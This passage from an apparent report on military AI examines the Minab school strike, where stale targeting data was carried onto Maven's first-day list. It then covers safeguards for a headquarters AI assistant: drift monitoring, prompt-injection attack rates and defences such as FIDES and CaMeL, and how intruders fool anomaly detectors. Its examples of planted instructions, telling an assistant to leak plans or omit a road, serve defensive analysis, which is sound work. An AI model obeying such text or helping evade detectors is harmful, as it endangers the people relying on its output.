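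People familiar with the inquiry say that a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that this tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

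The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office called it "unable to meet current needs". Its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists. Stale entries were a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began refreshing several thousand old targets there and took more than a year to update the critical information.

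### Warnings, vetting and the first day's list

The targeting software apparently did warn that data was old. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts had updated intelligence on mobile and higher-threat targets first. That order makes sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified.

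Other officials say reviewers stayed highly confident that the target was military as it passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders (The New Indian Express, 2026, summarising Bloomberg's reporting). The two accounts can both be true. An old entry is not necessarily wrong, and if much of the list was over ten years old, reviewers may have seen so many age alerts that they gave each one little weight. The people who dismissed the alerts may also have been different from those who reviewed the target.

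It is unclear whether anyone formally vetted the target. In target vetting, officials check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target by looking at new imagery and at disagreements about what a site is. US doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, vetted targets in some form before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that nobody has established whether the command started the optional process.

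The plan itself created time pressure, because officials wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it was then among the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the inquiry say that staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

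### The attack and the death toll

The US and Israeli strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). When teachers heard about the bombing, they began phoning parents to collect their children, and many families were still on their way when missiles hit the school. The provincial governor put the strike at 10:45, but a teacher and an Iranian newspaper quoted by Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths, put it between 11:16 and 11:20. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* could not confirm how many weapons hit the school but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

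| Who counted | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157, all identified by name | 123, all aged 13 or under |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 182 | 168 |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable minimum because its researchers matched names, ages and families across dozens of sources. The group's range runs up to 168, but that number may come from a misunderstanding, since the prosecutor described it as the earlier total for everyone killed, not just children. Even the lowest count makes this the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

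### An inquiry without a published report

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had pointed to US responsibility, according to Cohen. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, who submitted a report in April.

The usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. CNN's other sources said both could have gone ahead, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

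A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Unlike the other accounts, the mission found that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This finding could be consistent with the old database entry, but if it is true, correcting the entry was only one of the checks needed.

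The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on a school in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report on the strike until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion.

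### What part AI played

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some of Central Command's staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

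Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can both be true, because software that has no function for detecting old data has not malfunctioned when it misses some. But a reviewer who believes the software detects old data will check less. A line on the screen stating that nobody has verified the entry's age would correct that belief and take very little work to add.

Former military officials blame people rather than AI, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They say that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts built by hand over decades, that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Reuters later found the school in Iranian business listings. Officials quoted by Klare also called the strike "human error in wartime".

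Old data caused such errors before AI. In May 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to catch the mistake still listed the embassy's former address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead.

The former officials explain well where the wrong entry came from, but not why nobody caught it in February 2026. By then Maven was combining the intelligence and ranking the targets, which saved the staff hours that they could have spent comparing new images with old ones. The evidence, most of it anonymous, suggests that Maven did not create the error but quickly carried it onto the first day's list, and that some of the staff checked less because they expected the software to check for them. The unreleased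 report is important because Palantir has an interest in denying any fault and military officials have an interest in putting some of the blame on the software.

### Safeguards that follow from the case

Showing the age of each intelligence entry is easy, but commanders bypassed the alerts reported by CNN, which did roughly that. An old date should therefore also restrict how the entry can be used. For example, the software could block any fixed target whose latest image is more than 90 days old until a named officer approves an exception. It should also show when somebody last compared a new image with an older one. If it showed when somebody last opened the file instead, the repeated reviews of the Minab building would have made its entry look up to date.

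A link between the analyst's tool and MIDB could have shown the 2019 remark to the people choosing targets, but someone would still have had to decide whether it was right. Someone should therefore be responsible for resolving each conflict between databases by a deadline, and the target should stay off the list until then. Linking the systems fully could take years, judging by the delays to MARS. In the meantime, staff could search every database by map coordinates before approving a fixed target, which is slow but requires no new system.

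**Cross-checks with public maps.** Software can compare a target list with public maps and business listings in minutes. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings, and the check finds eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other targets. Reviewers would examine about 58 sites. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 19 hours, or less than three shifts. The check would still miss two civilian buildings, so it should supplement the ordinary review.

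An enemy could label an ammunition store as a school on a public map, so a match should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal from the target list. Looking up targets one by one on a public website could also reveal them, so staff should download the maps beforehand. Checking targets against public maps is still probably the best value of all the safeguards, because the evidence of a school in Minab was public. The Pentagon announced an AI project along these lines in June.

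Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have also made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so the same wrong entry could come back in the next plan. Another danger is that the new checks may lead staff to rely on Maven even more. They already relied on it to catch stale data when it apparently had no such function.

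Commanders should not be able to skip vetting for fixed targets that planners choose in advance. A building that has been on a target list for ten years can wait another day for a new image. The rule needs an exception for urgent targets, such as a launcher that is about to fire, with a written reason each time. Vetting would have helped in Minab only if the reviewers had used recent images. According to The New York Times, as cited in the June story on the analyst's remark, targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years.

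The military is also short of people to do this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Making vetting mandatory without adding staff would probably lead reviewers to sign off faster, with less scrutiny of each target.

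**Limits on pace.** The number of targets a headquarters can check is the number of reviewers times the minutes each has, divided by the minutes per review. Ten reviewers working eight hours each can check 240 targets a day at 20 minutes per target. If the plan has 1,000 targets for that day, the commander can add reviewers, start earlier, shorten the list or formally accept that 760 targets will go unchecked.

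There is a serious argument for hitting air defences and missile launchers quickly, because a slower opening attack gives the enemy time to hide its forces or strike back, which could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The argument is much weaker for a building whose destruction could wait until the second day. A limit on unchecked fixed targets would slow only the strikes that gain least from speed.

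**Civilian-protection staff.** In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to map where civilians are before an attack and analyse the risks to them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) reports that around 200 people once worked on this mission and that the cuts removed about 90% of it. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few of the posts.

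One person who spends 20 minutes on each target would need 42 working days to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need just over four. A real assessment of civilian risk takes longer than that, but the comparison shows that the original team could have looked at a good part of the first day's list and one person could not.

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials on the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so restoring the posts would not be enough. The review had become routine but was never compulsory, and the officials were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the school. The case for funding these specialists is still strong, because they look for civilians while everyone else is looking for targets. The cuts also stopped an office from updating the no-strike lists, according to Wes Bryant, who worked there.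 He told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

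## Monitoring, containing and recovering from failures

The evidence behind an authorisation goes out of date if nobody maintains it, just as a no-strike list does. The headquarters assistant passed its tests on last year's reports. Since then, the division may have moved to another country, or the officers who edit the assistant's drafts may have stopped reading the source reports. Somebody has to notice such changes, know what to switch off, and have another way to brief the commander in the morning.

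### What to watch

Staff often learn only later whether an AI-written summary was right. If Tuesday's summary lists a bridge as intact and a patrol finds it destroyed that afternoon, an officer should record the error and the version of the model that wrote the summary.

Events confirmed in this way are a biased sample, because patrols tend to go to places the summary mentions. If the assistant never mentions the eastern road, nobody may go there and discover what the summary missed. The staff therefore also need to compare the summary with the original reports. Each afternoon, an officer who has not seen the summary could pick out the night's 20 most important reports, and a colleague could count how many the summary left out.

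The staff should decide in advance how many omissions will trigger an alarm. If the assistant normally misses 5% of important reports, it will miss about seven of the 140 in an average week. An alarm set at 13 omissions in a week would go off by chance about once a year. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would have a 65% chance of going off in the first week and nearly 90% by the end of the second. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms.

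Drift can occur even when nobody has changed the model. A new brigade may join the division and use its own abbreviations, or the fighting may move to a city whose districts share names with villages elsewhere. Staff can look for changes in the incoming reports to spot a possible problem before errors accumulate, though such changes do not prove that accuracy has fallen.

The DoD's guide to AI security tells owners to define the conditions for retraining a model before they deploy it. It sets no accuracy thresholds for monitoring and no general performance standard. Its table of monitoring controls recommends trend analysis for the infrastructure layer but not for the model, even though drift is a trend in the model's results. The guide also lets an authorising official accept the risk of not monitoring a system at all, with a written justification.

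| What to watch | Sign of trouble | Who gets the alarm | What they may switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13 or more omissions in a week | The intelligence officer | The assistant's draft |
| Incoming reports | A new format, or a unit that vanishes from the drafts | The engineer | Nothing at first, but the engineer warns the officer who edits |
| Queries | One account asks hundreds of similar questions overnight | Security staff on duty | That account |
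| Model and data files | A fingerprint changes without an approved update | Security staff on duty | The whole assistant |
| Officers' edits | Corrections fall from a dozen per draft to one | The chief of staff | Nothing, until a planted error shows why |

When an officer corrects the AI assistant's output less often, the assistant may have improved or the officer may have stopped checking. The chief of staff can't tell which from the number of corrections alone, and needs to plant an error in the output to see whether the officer catches it.

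The duty officer should be able to switch off the open-source feed or the whole assistant at any hour without asking anyone. Switching either back on should need the owner's approval. This arrangement suits the assistant because a mistaken shutdown only gives the staff some extra work, but it would be a poor fit for a missile-defence system, where a mistaken shutdown could let a missile through.

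Making the AI assistant easy to switch off also creates a vulnerability, because an enemy who can trigger the alarm can choose when the headquarters has to work without it. Staff should therefore treat a burst of alarms just before an operation as a possible attack in itself.

### Limiting what planted text can do

Monitoring catches many faults only after they have done some harm. Containment limits in advance how much harm a fault can do, and it matters most for a language model that reads text from untrusted sources.

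Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which intruders used against the US Army's website in 2010. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers solved it by setting the structure of the database command before inserting the user's text. Better detection of malicious text had not been enough. The same solution does not work inside a language model, because English has no grammar that marks one sentence as an instruction and the next as information.

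Filters and special training reduce the number of successful attacks. But Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. An enemy who plants instructions in one article a night would make a hundred attempts in just over three months.

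It is safer to assume that the model will sometimes follow planted text and to restrict what it can then do. Under the principle of least privilege, which applies to programs as well as people, the assistant's account can be limited to reading the night's reports and writing to one draft folder. If the assistant then tries to follow a planted instruction to retrieve the artillery plan, it cannot open the file.

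A program called Progent enforces such limits on AI agents by checking every action against a list of permissions. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open-weight model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get round Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hand-written attack on a weak model. They warn that researchers have tested most defences of this kind only against fixed lists of attacks, which is how the twelve broken defences came to be seen as effective.

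Separating networks protects secrets better than it protects the accuracy of the AI's output. A one-way link can bring news articles onto the secret network while physically preventing data from leaving. If an article contained a planted instruction to send the division's plans to an outside address, the attempt would fail, but an instruction to leave out the eastern road would still reach the AI and could make its output inaccurate.

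A person should approve any action with serious consequences. If a later version of the assistant could assign drones, an officer should see the proposed task and the report that prompted it before the drone moves. But an officer who has to approve 200 trivial steps a night will soon approve them without reading, so the program should request approval only when the consequences are serious.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

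Some newer designs prevent untrusted text from choosing what the system does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Microsoft's FIDES. In the paper's example, a user asks an AI agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's top email to an attacker.

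1. The system labels every piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. The user's request is trusted, and the emails are not.
2. The planner, the language model that chooses the actions, fetches the emails without seeing them. The system stores the text and gives the planner only a placeholder, rather like a numbered sealed envelope.
3. The planner passes the envelope to a second language model, which writes the summary but has no tools and cannot send anything. The summary goes into another sealed envelope, which also counts as untrusted.
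4. Before the message goes out, ordinary program code checks the labels against fixed rules. The decision to send it and the manager's address both came from the user's request, so the code allows the message even though its text is untrusted.

If the planner had opened the first envelope, the code would treat everything the planner chose afterwards as untrusted and block the message. The attacker's wording makes no difference, because the code checks only the labels.

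Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 planted attacks. Using the model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. The protection made the agent less useful, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | Completed by an ordinary agent | Completed by FIDES with its rules |
|---|---|---|
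| Office work | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss comes from the rules themselves. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES prevents. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up the placeholders. Using o1, a stronger model of the time, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less.

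The perfect security score depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a headquarters does not know in advance where the enemy will plant text. A unit report that seems trustworthy might quote a local social media post word for word. The staff would have to label that passage separately, or any text the enemy planted in it would be treated as trusted data.

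CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter. It turns the user's request into a short program before reading any untrusted data, so nothing in an email can add a step. It also records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before each action. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures showing that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack of the kind it was designed for. It also needed nearly three times as much text processing.

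That modest loss in performance depends on the type of task. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, for example because the agent must follow a legitimate instruction on a checkout page. CaMeL let no attack succeed on this benchmark, but it completed none of the tasks.

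A more flexible design called DRIFT completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 53% for an undefended agent, and cut successful attacks from 38% to under 1%. Three of the researchers who created the benchmark had also helped build DRIFT. Because agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking, although asking would often be right in a headquarters.

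The headquarters assistant does much the same job every night, so a fixed plan would make it only slightly less useful. A fixed plan would limit a research tool that follows up leads for an intelligence analyst far more, because each document determines what to look for next.

However, these designs mainly protect actions, and the assistant only produces text. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a planted instruction could still make the second model write an empty summary. The authorising official has already set the assistant's most important protection, a condition that keeps open-source text and unit reports in separate runs.

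FIDES suggests recovering some of what is lost under that condition by restricting the second model's answers to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. For each social media post, the assistant could extract a map square, a type of vehicle and an hour. With 1,000 squares, ten types and 24 hours, an enemy could choose among 240,000 false sightings but could not pass on a sentence telling the main model to ignore the eastern road. The main model could then match the sighting to a patrol report. The staff would need to test this themselves, because Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their benchmark test.

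Planted text can also affect later summaries through the assistant's memory. If the assistant saves notes for later nights, an article planted on Monday can distort Thursday's summary, even after the article has dropped out of the feed. *SPA* (2026) proposes attaching the labels to saved material so that untrusted text is still treated as untrusted in later requests. For a nightly summary, it is simpler to start each run with an empty memory and let the officer add anything that needs to carry over.

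### Detecting intruders with machine learning

None of these designs protects the assistant from an intruder who controls its server. Security teams use machine learning to look for such intruders. One type of detector learns from examples of past attacks. Another learns a network's normal activity and flags anything unusual, so it can catch new attack methods.

Programs that respond to an attack, for example by shutting down a suspicious process, need somewhere safe to learn. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) describes training environments where an attacking program and a defending program practise against each other. Some simulate computers and attacks in code, while others use virtual machines that run real software. The paper also discusses a "reality gap" between these environments and working networks.

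A detector trained on a steady office network would probably face very different conditions at a field headquarters, where servers move, radio links drop several times a day, and whole units join or leave the network within hours. It could flag much of this normal activity as an attack. If it learned to ignore such disruption, it might also miss an intruder who connects when a link comes back.

There is little research on the people who use these detectors. *Contextualized AI for Cyber Defense* (Haryanto, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) screened 4,231 papers on AI and cybersecurity and counted 48 that directly studied how to make such systems robust, but only four on how organisations should govern them. The counts are rough because a language model did the screening from abstracts. The network-defence paper that Wijaya and Riduan cite may not exist, so it adds no reliable evidence.

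As with the rare missile launchers in the accuracy tests, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Take a network with one million events a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

> True alarms: 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10
>
> False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
>
> Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

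At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 84 hours a day, or 11 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the workload. For half the alarms to be real attacks, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 harmless events.

The detector can still be useful. If all ten malicious events belong to one break-in, the analysts need to find only one of them. Checking 100 alarms at random would give them about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and checking the most suspicious alarms first should improve their chances. They have to work quickly, though, because the AI models needed so little time in the Zero Energy test.

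Requiring two kinds of evidence also reduces false alarms. If a second detector monitored logins instead of network traffic, had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, only about one harmless event a day would set off both. In practice some mistakes would coincide, because a supplier's legitimate update can produce unusual traffic and logins at the same time.

An AI assistant that opens hundreds of files in the middle of the night may look like an intruder. The DoD requires a written agreement whenever an AI system exchanges data with systems outside its own authorised boundary, partly so that the defenders of those systems do not mistake its activity for an attack.

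An intruder can also target the detector. One way to avoid detection is to copy files only when the staff usually do. If the detector keeps learning from recent traffic, the intruder can copy slightly more each day until the detector classifies a large theft as normal. Engineers can make this harder by comparing each new version of the detector with one trained on older data, and by staging a known intrusion to check that the new version still detects it. A few fixed rules also help, because an intruder can't change them by altering the traffic. For example, an alarm should always go off if the supplier's maintenance account opens a summary.

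With 1,000 false alarms a day, a program that disconnected every suspicious machine could itself shut down the headquarters. Automatic responses should be small and easy to reverse, such as isolating one application, as the Army's tools did during NGC2 testing. A person should decide whether to cut the link to a brigade.

### Getting back to work

When a new version of the model causes problems, the staff can recover fastest by going back to the old one, if they kept it along with its instructions and settings. One of the DoD's controls for deployed systems calls for keeping previous configurations, but another calls for removing previous versions of software, which may contain flaws that an update fixed. The staff could keep the old version on an encrypted drive that they connect only when they need it.

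A backup helps only if the data in it has not been tampered with. If an intruder shifted a hospital's marked boundary three weeks ago, last night's backup contains the wrong boundary too. Staff need backups from several dates, with the cryptographic fingerprints used to check them stored where the intruder could not reach them.

Restoring the model does not correct the decisions it has already influenced, which is easy to forget once its output looks normal again. If the assistant ignored one road for nine days, somebody must review the nine daily summaries, tell the commander which ones to distrust, and warn any unit still acting on them.

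The DoD's guide recommends contingency plans, training and tests for the infrastructure layer but not for the model. A plan for the server alone would cover a power cut, but not a model that keeps running but writes bad summaries.

Reading 200 reports at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, so five officers could finish in 80 minutes and then write the summary. The plan should name the five, because otherwise everyone will assume that someone else is doing it. They should also read the reports and write the summary themselves, perhaps once a month, because officers who have only ever edited the assistant's drafts may not know which reports can wait.

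**Working without communications.** The assistant should run on a server at the headquarters and keep the latest reports there, so that a jammed satellite link does not stop it. Each item in the summary should show the commander the time of the report it came from, because a unit last heard from at 02:10 may have moved by 06:00.

Logins can also fail when the communications link goes down. If each computer stores an officer's login for only a few hours, a long outage locks everyone out, but if it stores the login for a month, an enemy who captures a laptop may have a month to use it. The right limit depends on how long links usually stay down and how likely the headquarters is to lose equipment. When the link returns, the software should show any conflicts between the local and central records instead of letting the newest entry overwrite the rest.

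**Keeping the evidence.** Engineers who rush to restart or wipe a server after a failure may destroy the evidence of its cause. They should first copy the logs, including the reports given to the model, the model's version and instructions, its draft, and the officer's edits. Without the original reports, an investigator cannot tell whether the failure came from a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. The system should send its logs to a separate machine as it creates them, because an intruder with the administrator's password could otherwise delete them.

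**Reporting the incident.** The first incident report should go out before anyone knows the cause. Another division that runs the same model needs to know within hours that the model may be leaving out reports, even if the explanation takes weeks. The Senate bill with the 72-hour limit would cover reports from suppliers to the DoD, but not warnings between headquarters. Incident reports should also include near misses, such as a missing road that an officer notices before the briefing, because the same fault might otherwise be found only after an ambush.

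### Patching and the NSA outage

Security updates can put a system out of action. In October 2026, researchers using AI tools found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to install the fixes immediately. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, the agencies advised anyone who couldn't to take the affected systems offline.

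On 17 November, the NSA's internal network for classified information, NSANet, went down. The agency called this a temporary degradation during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart as expected after the PHP updates. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack.

*NSA outage disrupts US intelligence facility supporting Middle East operations*, a Hindustan Times article relaying CNN's reporting, says that during the war with Iran, staff at a site in Georgia could not use the network to reach colleagues deployed in the Middle East. They switched to backup systems and other channels. The NSA also told non-essential staff at its Maryland headquarters to stay away.

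Accounts of the recovery differ. Sources told CBS News that the network was running again, but that the NSA kept staggering arrivals in case the network could not cope with everyone logging in at once. A senior official told CNN that recovery was going more slowly than expected. The NSA said that its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. A former NSA official quoted in Business Standard's *What is NSANet, the classified US intelligence network hit by an outage?* thought the outage would affect analysis and reporting, and called it "alarming, but likely not crippling".

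The backup channels seem to have worked, though most of the assurances come from the agency itself. Its staff also had a backup to switch to, which a division headquarters with one rack of servers might not have.

Delaying the update would also have been risky, because an update shows attackers where the flaw was. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) describes a Google report that hackers now use language models to find flaws by working backwards from the updates that fix them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. If that is right, defenders will face more urgent updates and have less time to test each one.

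How long to test an update before installing it depends largely on how exposed the system is. In a hypothetical example, installing an update immediately has a 5% chance of causing an outage, and testing it for a week first lowers this to 1%. If a public web server has a 1% chance of a break-in each day without the update, the week of testing adds about a 7% chance of a break-in and lowers the outage risk by only four percentage points, so the staff should update immediately. On an isolated network where the daily chance is 0.1%, the week adds only about 0.7%, and testing first may be the better choice. But a break-in that exposes the division's plans is worse than most outages, so the staff should weigh the harm as well as the chances.

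A week of testing will not catch every defect. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Microsoft traced part of its worldwide outage of 11 November to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer. The staff need a way to reverse an update long after it appears to have worked.

The headquarters can reduce the conflict by updating its two servers on different days. It could update the one with the backup model first, restart it, and use it to produce the morning summary. If that works, the engineers update the main server the next day, unless that is the eve of an operation. If the backup server fails to restart, the main one is still running, and the five officers know they may have to come in early.
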